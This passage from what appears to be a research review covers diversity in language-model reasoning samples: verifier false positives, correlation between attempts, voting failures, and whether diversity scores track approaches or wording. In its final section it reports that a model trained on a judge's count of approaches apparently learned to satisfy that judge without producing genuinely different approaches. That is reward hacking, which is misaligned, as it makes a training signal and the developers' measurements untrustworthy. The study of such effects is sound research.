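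Without training, reading made the base model worse in every round. Among the trained models, the last two rows differ only in the reward for the attempts, and the pass@k reward raised the reader's accuracy by 6.5 points. So varied attempts can help a capable reader even where they would not help a vote, and improving the pool is largely compatible with improving the selector. The effect was less consistent when training started from the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used scientific problems. The pass@k reward then raised accuracy by 2.4 points on competition mathematics and lowered it by 0.6 on the scientific benchmark.

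The third row also shows that a trained reader can score higher than its own pass@4, reaching 31.5% compared with 27.4%. Training may have made the model better at solving problems in the reader's format, and three rounds involve far more generations than four attempts.

### Training on the pool itself

In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model on the chains instead of putting them in a prompt. Their method, TTT-Consolidate, adds a small set of extra weights to the model and uses a few training steps to make the eight chains for the current problem more probable. The model then answers the question without seeing the chains. Beforehand, the researchers train the starting values of these weights on thousands of other problems, so that the brief training leads to a correct answer and not just to a copy of the chains.

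TTT-Consolidate was tested on pools of eight chains in which at most three were right. Across ten benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 35.4% with TTT-Consolidate and 22.7% with a majority vote. Voting over 18 chains, which took 1.5 times the total computation of TTT-Consolidate, scored 22.6%. These pools deliberately favour any method that can overrule a majority, so the 12.7-point gain doesn't show how much the method would gain on an ordinary pool.

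The method also produced correct answers from pools in which all eight chains were wrong. With the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on these pools averaged 41% over the ten benchmarks, about double the best result from reading the chains in a prompt. The same model averaged 47% when it solved the benchmark problems on its own with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, so much of the 41% may come from the model's own ability rather than from useful fragments in the wrong chains. The wrong chains still seem to help, because increasing their number from 2 to 16 raised the smaller model's average on three benchmarks from 15.2% to 26.5%.

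One of their tests is relevant to every method in which a model reads the chains. They took pools in which most chains were right and swapped the final answers, leaving the reasoning unchanged, so that most chains ended in a wrong answer. A reader model trained by reinforcement learning lost up to 64 points and an untrained one up to 52, while TTT-Consolidate lost between 5 and 17. Readers of this size evidently rely heavily on counting final answers, which may be why some readers in *HeavySkill* did no better than a vote.

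### When more attempts do harm

Many systems sample until some checker accepts an answer. Let $p$ be the success rate on a problem, and let $\varepsilon$ be the checker's false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts every right answer, the first answer to pass is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\varepsilon}.$$

Further attempts can't improve this figure, because the search stops at the first answer that passes. With a false-positive rate of 5%, problems of different difficulty turn out very differently:

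| Success rate | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 18 | 9% |

Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit using programs checked by unit tests, with a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Additional attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses, so the best number of attempts was often small. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, which leaves the later attempts for hard tasks, where an accepted program is much more likely to be wrong. Weaker models also wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so sampling could not make them match stronger ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also finds that less accurate models have more false positives, on three programming benchmarks, two of them with more thorough tests.

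The problem exists in mathematics too. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers problems on which only one attempt in $N$ passes the checker. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong when one attempt in ten passes, and about half are wrong when one in fifty does. Experts who re-marked accepted solutions confirmed that the share of wrong ones rises with the number of attempts needed. Language models given the same task underestimated it.

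Better selection may not find the rare right answers in a large pool, because large pools add coverage mainly on problems with low success rates, where even a good checker is least reliable.

### Where checking is exact

If the false-positive rate is zero, the formula gives 1 for every success rate. Formal proof comes closest to this. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. One valid proof among 10,000 attempts is then enough, so accuracy equals coverage. Brown and colleagues contrast this with unit tests, which try a program on a limited number of inputs and can pass a faulty program or fail a sound one. The proof checker can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so an error in translation can still lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

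Some informal problems can also be checked exactly. A few lines of code can confirm that a Countdown solution uses the right numbers and reaches its target, so mode-conditioning's 8-point gain in coverage on Countdown means 8 more puzzles solved in every hundred. AIME problems rarely allow such a check, so the coverage that mode-conditioning gained on AIME 2025 helps a user only when the selector can find the extra right answers.

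## Are the errors of repeated samples correlated?

Attempts at any one problem are independent, but results pooled over a benchmark whose problems differ in difficulty are strongly correlated. Two arguments about steering attempts apart confuse these cases. Supporters often argue that if a model keeps making the same mistakes, ten attempts should be worth far fewer than ten independent ones. Nitarach replies that random sampling has already removed the correlation, so varied prompts have none left to remove.

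Attempts are independent because the software starts each one from the same prompt and makes fresh random draws, so the outcome of one has no effect on another. They are not independent when they also share something else, such as a context window or a time limit. Independent attempts can still all fail in the same way, just as a coin that lands tails 99% of the time gives long runs of tails even though no toss affects the next.

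Bay and Yearick tested for correlation using five separate sets of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each MATH-500 problem. If attempts at a problem were positively correlated within a set, the problem's success rate would vary between sets more than expected by chance. From this variation, they estimated a correlation of 0.0007. When they pooled the 500 problems, the correlation was 0.40.

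### How unequal difficulty looks like correlation

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half the problems in a benchmark and 0.01 on the other half, and it makes two attempts at a problem picked at random. If the first attempt is right, the problem is almost certainly an easy one, and the second attempt is right 89% of the time. If the first is wrong, the second is right only 9% of the time. The difference between these two figures, 0.80, is the correlation between the attempts. For any given problem, however, the two attempts are independent.

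In general, if $p$ is the success rate on a problem and $m$ is its average over the benchmark, the pooled correlation is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}.$$

Here $m$ is 0.455 and the variance of $p$ is 0.198, which again gives 0.80. The formula contains only success rates, so $r$ measures how much those rates differ between problems.

Independent attempts can look correlated if we consider only the average success rate across problems of different difficulty. For example, if a model's success rate per attempt is 0.9 on half the problems and 0.01 on the other half, the average is 0.455. Ten independent attempts at a problem with that average rate would solve it with probability 0.998. But the model's actual pass@10 is almost 1 on the easy problems and 0.10 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.55. Making the attempts more diverse can't close this gap unless it raises the model's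 success rate on the hard problems.

### What ten attempts are worth

A standard formula from survey research converts correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

The effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent outcomes whose average would have the same variance as the average of $N$ correlated outcomes. If each outcome has variance $m(1-m)$ and every pair has correlation $r$, that variance is $m(1-m)[1+(N-1)r]/N$. Survey researchers need this measure because ten people from one household tell them less about a country than ten people from different households.

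In the example, ten attempts at one problem count as $10/(1+9\times0.80)$, or about 1.2, independent observations. This is the right figure for estimating the model's average success rate. Ten attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen problems count as about 122 independent observations, while one attempt at each of 1,000 problems counts as the full 1,000. Attempts at a single problem never count as more than $1/r$, or 1.25, however many there are.

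Correlations are not much lower on real benchmarks. Bay and Yearick found pooled correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 in the data of Brown and colleagues, so 10,000 attempts at a problem gave about as much information about average accuracy as two independent attempts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar result for models that judge answers, where ten repeated ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

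The formula does not apply to coverage. In the example, average coverage is above 0.999 with 1,000 attempts per problem, although the effective number of attempts is still below 1.25. Bay and Yearick state that the formula does not apply to choosing an answer either.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, calculate the effective number of attempts in voting. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, they found a pooled correlation of 0.59, at which 32 attempts count as about 1.7. They also note that attempts at any given problem are independent of each other, so the pooled correlation summarizes how much difficulty varies between problems. The correlation was useful for predicting how soon voting stops helping. If every problem had the model's average success rate of 79%, a vote over 32 attempts would almost never be wrong, but the actual accuracy was 81.9%.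 A statistical model that let success rates vary between problems came within 1.5 points of the actual accuracy for all three language models they tested.

Their score counts a vote as correct if more than half the attempts are right, and counts an exact tie as correct half the time. An ordinary vote can succeed with far fewer correct attempts if the wrong answers differ from one another. The correlation doesn't measure whether they differ, because it depends only on which attempts are right.

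### The estimate from the olympiad competition

Nitarach used the same formula to explain why varied prompts ought to help a vote. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts would count as only 2.6 independent ones. He then estimated the correlation problem by problem in his own runs and got 19 values, all negative. He concluded that diverse prompts cannot reduce a correlation that is already at or below zero.

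The estimates could not have come out any other way. For a problem with $v$ correct attempts out of $N$, and $q=v/N$, his estimator is

$$\hat r=\frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-q^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right, and $q^2$ is meant to be the share expected from independent attempts. But $q$ comes from the same attempts, and the numerator simplifies to

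$$\frac vN\left(\frac{v-1}{N-1}-\frac vN\right)=-\frac vN\cdot\frac{N-v}{N(N-1)}=-\frac{q(1-q)}{N-1}.$$

Dividing by $q(1-q)$ leaves

$$\hat r=-\frac{1}{N-1},$$

whatever the number of correct attempts. This reproduces every value that Nitarach reports:

| Attempts counted | Value of the estimator |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.500 |
| 5 | −0.250 |
| 7 | −0.167 |
| 8 | −0.143 |
| 11 | −0.100 |
| 16 | −0.067 |

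The 7 and the 11 are presumably problems on which some attempts were cancelled or gave no answer. Nitarach recognises that −0.5 is the lowest possible value for three attempts and treats those estimates as evidence only of the sign. But the sign is as inevitable as the size, whatever the number of attempts.

The estimate is negative for the same reason as with cards dealt without replacement. If three of eight attempts are right and one of those three is set aside, only two of the remaining seven are right, so a correct attempt always seems to make the others less likely to be correct. The estimate would still be −0.143 if a faulty server returned one correct chain four times and one wrong chain four times, although those attempts would plainly not be independent. If all eight attempts were copies of one chain, they would all be right or all be wrong, and Nitarach leaves such problems out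 because the estimator is undefined for them.

Nitarach attributes the negative values to wrong answers scattering over many different numbers. That may be true of his runs, but the estimator can't show this because it uses only the number of correct attempts. The true correlation also can't be negative for repeated draws from one prompt. Bay and Yearick show that for any series of interchangeable attempts that could continue indefinitely, the correlation equals a variance divided by a positive number. Yet they cite Nitarach's finding without noticing the problem.

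Nitarach is right that there is no correlation within a problem for varied prompts to remove, but this is true at any temperature and for any prompt. It would be true even of a model that gave the same wrong answer 99% of the time, and such a model might benefit greatly from trying something else. The competition scores, which don't depend on the estimate, still show no benefit from his mixed prompts.

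### How far wrong answers agree

Models and settings differ in how often wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, which can greatly affect the result of a vote. In Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 data, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a success rate above one half on only 20% of the problems, but a vote over 256 attempts got 45% right. More than half of those successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, where the wrong answers were scattered enough for the right one to be the most common.

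Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the agreement directly. If a model makes $n$ wrong attempts at a problem and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, the chance that two different wrong attempts agree is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If six wrong attempts give the answer 12 four times and two other answers once each, $C$ is $12/30$, or 0.4. It would be 0 if all six answers were different and 1 if they were all the same.

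The main comparison uses Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. The weights are the same in both cases, so differences in training can't explain the results. With the mode off, the 8B model still writes a solution, but on MATH-500 it averages 1,200 tokens instead of 5,251. Althoubi made eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, at a temperature of 0.6. (With four other models, the study has 74,944 attempts in all.) These are the results on three of the benchmarks:

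| Model and benchmark | Chance that two wrong attempts agree, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Problems with at most three of eight attempts right, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
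| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |

Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, with a median increase of 0.13. Part of this increase could come from a difference in the problems compared, because a model that reasons at length makes mistakes mostly on the hardest ones. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two mistakes in each mode. Agreement still rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems, by a median of 0.12. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is mainly that agreement rose in every combination tested.

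One possible explanation is that longer reasoning removes careless slips, which differ from sample to sample, and leaves misunderstandings that recur. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because a strong model that keeps giving the true answer would be marked wrong every time.

Voting did not become less useful overall, because reasoning also made mistakes much rarer. On MATH-500, a vote over eight attempts removed about a quarter of a single attempt's errors, both for the four models with reasoning and for the four without. When one to three of the eight attempts were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. We would expect a lower rate with reasoning given the greater agreement, but the difference could be due to chance.

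Giving more weight to confident attempts, as Nitarach's system did, may do little to correct mistaken majorities. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes, with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### When a vote is usually worse than one attempt

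In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna shows that voting can lower accuracy when the wrong answers agree. He drew 64 attempts at each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at a temperature of 0.7. A 64-attempt vote had lower expected accuracy than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. He had predicted a rate of at least a third, and the prediction held on the 151 questions he had set aside as a test.

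Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The two results are compatible because voting loses less on the questions it hurts than it gains on those it helps. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.5, voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points, whereas it can raise accuracy by up to 60 points if the right answer leads with 0.4. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

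A strong majority was a poor guide to whether the vote was right. When at least three quarters of the attempts agreed, Qwen's vote was right on 52.5% of the questions and Llama's on 28.6%. Confidence in the final answer was just as high in attempts that disagreed with the majority. In further samples from Qwen, the chosen letter in a typical dissenting attempt was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next option. The differences between attempts therefore probably arise earlier in the chain, and raising the temperature on the final token alone would do little to vary the answers.

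These models are small and the questions are very hard for them. Llama scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With only four options, wrong answers are also more likely to coincide. The high rate of harm may not hold for stronger models or for mathematics, where the answer can be any number.

### Whether different models share errors

Different models share errors, which may limit how well sampling from several models prevents one model's repeated wrong answer from winning the vote. In multiple-choice tests, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option much more often than the one time in three expected by chance. The agreement was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *ReverseMath* (2026), which rewrote MATH-500 problems to ask for a different quantity, found that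 models from the same family tended to fail on the same rewritten problems.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%). Voting, or any other method that selects one of the models' answers, must fail on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1% of problems.

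Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail on the same problem. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the problems, and any two of them are wrong together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the errors are fully independent, all three fail on 12.5% of the problems. If the number of wrong models is always odd, all three fail on 25%, and if it is always even, all three never fail together.

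The measured overlap in errors also depends on the question format. When 79 GPQA-Diamond questions had answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same ten questions. With dozens of models, lucky guesses evidently hide many shared failures in multiple-choice tests.

Voting suffers more when samples give the same wrong answer than when they give different wrong answers to the same problem. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions but to none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six answers were right but in a form the grader didn't recognise. On another question, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. Agreement between families is therefore good evidence of a correct answer in mathematics, at least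 for these models, but weaker evidence where the models share a convention.

Chen also found that errors had a pooled correlation of 0.80 between attempts by the best model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy, because different questions are hard for different models. A vote over three different models beat a vote over three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and could be chance. Mixing models of unequal accuracy was worse than using the best one alone. Across all 455 trios of 15 models, the vote averaged 10 points below the trio's best member on the harder of two benchmarks.

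Accuracy matters so much because two models can be wrong together without any correlation. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they are both wrong with probability

$$e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

If two answers each have a 20% chance of being wrong, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similarly small benefit from lower correlation. They used models' internal activations to judge how often pairs of open models both accept a false claim. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but their rate of shared mistakes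 was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method of reading the activations, the rate was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

A weaker model may add little coverage too. *AutoformBench* (2026) gave nine recent models 341 tasks that involved writing mathematics in Lean. All nine solved the same 129 tasks, and 59 tasks went unsolved. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the stronger model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the weaker one solved.

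### What steering can change

Prompts, modes and outlines can't make attempts at a problem more independent than ordinary samples. A planner that assigns a different approach to each attempt can reduce overlap below the level of independent draws, but that advantage nearly disappears over many attempts. Steering mainly works by changing how likely the model is to give each answer, which can raise the success rate on a problem or spread out the wrong answers.

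In the earlier example where a long vote goes wrong, the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.40. If a change of prompt splits the 0.40 equally between two wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote and coverage with eight attempts stays at 94%. If the prompt instead raises the success rate to 0.45 and leaves the wrong answer at 0.40, the right answer also wins, and coverage rises to 99%.

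A lower pooled correlation does not reliably indicate either improvement. Yu and colleagues tested five models on 12 benchmarks, giving each of eight attempts a differently structured prompt. The correlation fell in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark combinations, by 16% on average, but voting accuracy changed by less than two points on average in every subject area, sometimes for the worse. This can happen when, for example, the success rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The problems then differ less in difficulty, and pass@8 on the hard problem rises from 0.57 to 0.94, but most attempts at it are still wrong. Because Yu and colleagues required a majority of correct attempts, their score would also not reflect any benefit from scattering the wrong answers.

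Scattering the wrong answers can correct a majority vote only when the right answer is among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered 150 questions 16 times, and the majority was right 78.4% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses in 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57%, the model would first have had to become more likely to find the right answer.

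## Do the chains differ in approach or only in wording?

A model can change every sentence of a solution and still use the same idea. Many methods for varying a model's attempts reward a diversity score or cite one as evidence, but the usual scores compare words, formulas or embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). A model rewarded for such a score, as in Diverse Parallel Thinking, may earn the reward just by rewording, which won't solve the problem if every chain relies on the same unworkable idea.

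In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish surface-level diversity (variation in wording, notation and layout) from approach-level diversity (variation in the strategies behind correct solutions). They tested whether common diversity scores track approach-level diversity, and whether training that keeps those scores high also keeps a model using several approaches.

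### What counts as a different approach

In their definition, two correct solutions to a problem take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structures that set up the problem, such as an auxiliary function or a direct substitution
- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry without them

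To see whether people could apply this definition, Lee and colleagues asked 17 graduate students to label 80 pairs of solutions to 20 MATH problems, with two students per pair. The students agreed on 64 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the rest. The researchers judged that half the pairs shared an approach, so students guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

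One of their examples shows why geometry solutions are hard to label by approach. The task is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. Qwen3-8B-Base wrote six correct solutions, all beginning with the angle bisector theorem to divide the side of length 9 into 5 and 4. Four then apply a formula for the bisector's length, one applies Stewart's theorem, and one applies the law of cosines. But the length formula follows from Stewart's theorem, so a reader could reasonably count two approaches or three.

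For larger numbers of solutions, Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort them into groups by approach and told it to merge groups when in doubt. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, as did a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.2 matched the final label on 62 of the 64 pairs on which the students had agreed, but on only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. Its counts therefore depend a good deal on how it classifies unclear cases.

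### How shared setup and paraphrase mislead the scores

A simple word-overlap score compares the sets of neighbouring word pairs in two solutions, $G(A)$ and $G(B)$:

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|G(A)\cap G(B)|}{|G(A)\cup G(B)|}.$$

Suppose each solution contains 100 word pairs. Two solutions with different approaches share 70 of them because both restate the problem, set it up and present the answer in the same way. Their distance is $1-70/130$, or 0.46. Two solutions with the same approach but different phrasing share only 50, so their distance is $1-50/150$, or 0.67. The score therefore wrongly rates the solutions that differ in phrasing as further apart than the solutions that differ in approach.

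Both effects appeared in the labelled data. On the typical problem, a word in one correct solution also occurred in about 61% of the correct solutions. When the overlap was higher than that, word-pair distance and embedding distance were both much worse at distinguishing different approaches from identical ones. Lee and colleagues also made light edits to solutions, such as changing $y=mx+b$ to $mx-y+b=0$. These edits made solutions with the same approach score as further apart than unedited solutions with different approaches. Because the edits were deliberate, they show how the scores can fail but not how often they fail on ordinary samples. Counting distinct equations has a similar weakness if the software treats a rearranged equation as new.

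In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect of wording by comparing summaries of the solutions. A model turns each solution into a short list of steps, and a second model computes an embedding of each step. The software measures the distance from each step in the shorter list to the closest step in the longer one, then averages these distances. A solution that only adds detail to another should therefore score as similar to it.

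In one test, several measures were used to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems, and a model judged whether the two used different strategies. It judged that they did for 53% of the pairs picked by reasoning path divergence, 48% with embeddings of whole summaries, 40% with embeddings of the full text, and 27% with random choice. The lead over summaries is only five problems. These results conflict with an earlier check of the collection the problems came from, in which a model judge found that all the solutions followed one strategy on 58% of problems. If that were right, no measure could succeed on much more than 42%, so the two checks evidently used different standards for what counts as a different strategy.

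### Telling two approaches from three

Lee and colleagues tested reasoning path divergence along with two word-overlap scores, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations. They compared pairs of sets, each containing four correct solutions, in which one set covered one more approach than the other according to the judge. They then counted how often each measure gave that set the higher score. The measures distinguished one approach from two fairly well, but did much worse with two versus three or three versus four. The pattern was the same with other embedding models and on OlympiadBench.

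Part of this drop follows from the arithmetic of small sets. Four solutions make six pairs:

| Approaches among four solutions | Pairs that differ in approach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 |

If a measure averages the distances over all six pairs, adding a second approach changes four of the pairs, but adding a third changes only one more. A measure with a weak but real signal would therefore also do well on the easiest comparison and poorly on the others. When Lee and colleagues tested individual pairs, the measures did about as well as they had at telling one approach from two, and reasoning path divergence did no better than counting shared word pairs. The scores therefore contain some information about approach, but too little to detect one more approach in a small set.

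Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got better results from embeddings in *The Illusion of Diversity*. They removed the final answers, embedded the remaining text and grouped nearby solutions, using a distance threshold tuned on human labels. On held-out pairs, the grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. Tuning a threshold can't fix a measure that ranks pairs in the wrong order, so the two studies probably also differ in how hard their pairs were to tell apart. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) likewise finds that the best automatic measure varies by task.

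### How many approaches strong models know

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared models' strategies for 80 American competition problems with 217 human strategies from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post solutions. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for several strategies in one response, each found between 46% and 69% of the human ones. Together they found 81%, along with 50 valid strategies not in the human collection.

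Repeating the request yielded new strategies, but fewer each time. On 20 of the problems, the four models found 144 different strategies in the first run, a total of 167 after the second and 177 after the third. The models can therefore produce more approaches than one response contains. But they wrote each list in a single context, where they could avoid repeating themselves, so these figures don't show how separate samples are distributed across the strategies.

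Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measure the diversity of separate samples in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They take four solutions per model and problem, use a model to group the correct ones by technique, and compute the entropy of the groups. If all four are correct, the entropy is 0 when they share a technique, 0.69 when they split evenly between two, and 1.39 when all differ. Entropy is higher when there are more techniques and when the solutions are spread more evenly across them.

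### Higher diversity scores with fewer approaches

Two training methods reward the usual diversity scores directly. DIVER (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, 2025) gives each correct chain a bonus for differing from the other chains for the same problem. One version rewards low word overlap, and another rewards formulas that none of the other chains contain. DQO (*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, 2025) rewards a group of chains for the volume that their embeddings span, measured by the same kind of determinant that Dipper uses to choose prompts.

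Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that DIVER raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 to 50.0%, which is 6.7 points, or two problems, above a competing method. They cite a judge model's ranking of DIVER's solutions as best in 76.4% of cases as evidence that their scores capture more than surface variation. However, the judge rated completeness, consistency, relevance and efficiency, which do not show whether two solutions take different approaches.

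Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with both methods and with ordinary GRPO. They then estimated how many approaches appear among 16 correct solutions to a problem. If a model has written $M$ correct solutions and $n_i$ of them use approach $i$, the estimate is

$$\text{cov@}16=\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right],$$

which applies the counting behind the pass@k estimator to each approach. Suppose all 64 attempts are correct, and three approaches account for 60, 3 and 1 of them. The terms are 1, 0.58 and 0.25, so the estimate is 1.83. A fall in this number can therefore mean that some approaches have become rare without disappearing.

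These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with accuracy on OlympiadBench and approaches counted on MATH problems:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches among 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 |
| DIVER, word overlap | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, formulas | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |

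DIVER kept its own diversity scores up during training, but the number of approaches fell. The number also fell for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 1.96 to between 1.51 and 1.57 with the diversity rewards and to 1.76 with GRPO. The differences among the training methods are less certain. Over three training runs of the smaller model, GRPO averaged 1.71 approaches and the diversity rewards averaged between 1.61 and 1.75, so it is unclear whether the diversity rewards preserved more approaches than GRPO or fewer. With Claude as the judge, the base model had 2.13 approaches and every trained model had between 1.71 and 1.79.

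Lee and colleagues calculated that 80.6% of a later rise in DIVER's word-overlap score came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if about 80% of the pairs shared an approach, they would account for about 80% of the rise even if all the pairs had moved apart equally. The formula score is stronger evidence, because it rose sharply within sets that used one approach and hardly changed in sets that used two.

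Coverage rose even though the number of approaches fell. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues counted approaches only on problems with at least 16 correct solutions in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.25, a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so losing an approach barely lowers coverage. The loss would matter more on problems that a model rarely solves, but those had too few correct solutions to be included in the count.

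Other studies also find that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports fewer kinds of solution after training in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. Of 128 Python problems, the model could solve 73 in several ways before training and as few as 22 afterwards. Replaying solutions during training reversed the loss.

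*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups chains into strategies by how training on one chain affects the others. Huang and colleagues compute the gradient of each chain's log-probability, as Wu and colleagues did to find modes, and take the inner product of two chains' gradients. A positive product means that reinforcing one chain also makes the other more likely. Two chains belong to the same strategy if their product is positive and they have similar effects on the remaining chains. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, common reinforcement-learning methods concentrate probability on one strategy. They also found that chains tended to reinforce each other when a judge model assigned them to the same solution method, although similar wording could explain some of that effect.

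The results of Fu and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their method, VEPO, gives extra weight to correct chains that the model considers unlikely, much like differential smoothing. They compared it with GRPO on 441 MATH-500 problems, using exactly eight correct solutions from each model so that higher accuracy could not by itself raise the number of strategies counted. The average was 2.68 strategies with VEPO and 2.31 with GRPO. VEPO doesn't reward the embedding groups used to count strategies, so training did not encourage the model to exploit them. Pass@32 on MATH-500 was nearly the same, at 92.6% with VEPO and 92.4% with GRPO.

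### Rewarding a judge's verdict

If word and formula scores are poor targets, a developer could reward the judge's count of approaches. Lee and colleagues tried this with a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, because GPT-5.2 would have been expensive to run throughout training. The judge grouped the correct chains for each problem by approach, and each chain in a group of $n$ received a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$. The bonuses total 2.8 for eight chains in one group and 4 for two groups of four. Two other versions used $1/n$ and a smoothed form of the square root.

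All three versions left fewer approaches than GRPO according to GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training:

| Training | Approaches counted by GPT-5.2 | Approaches counted by the training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Smoothed square root | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of $1/n$ | 1.49 | 1.71 |

With the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus, the number of approaches counted by the training judge fell by 18%, and the number counted by GPT-5.2 fell by 38%. GPT-5.2 had counted more approaches than the training judge before training, but it counted fewer afterwards. Most likely, the model learned to write solutions that the training judge would count as different approaches, even when another judge would count them as one. It had limited success, though, since the training judge's count stayed close to the GRPO level. Lee and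 colleagues tested this at only one model size.

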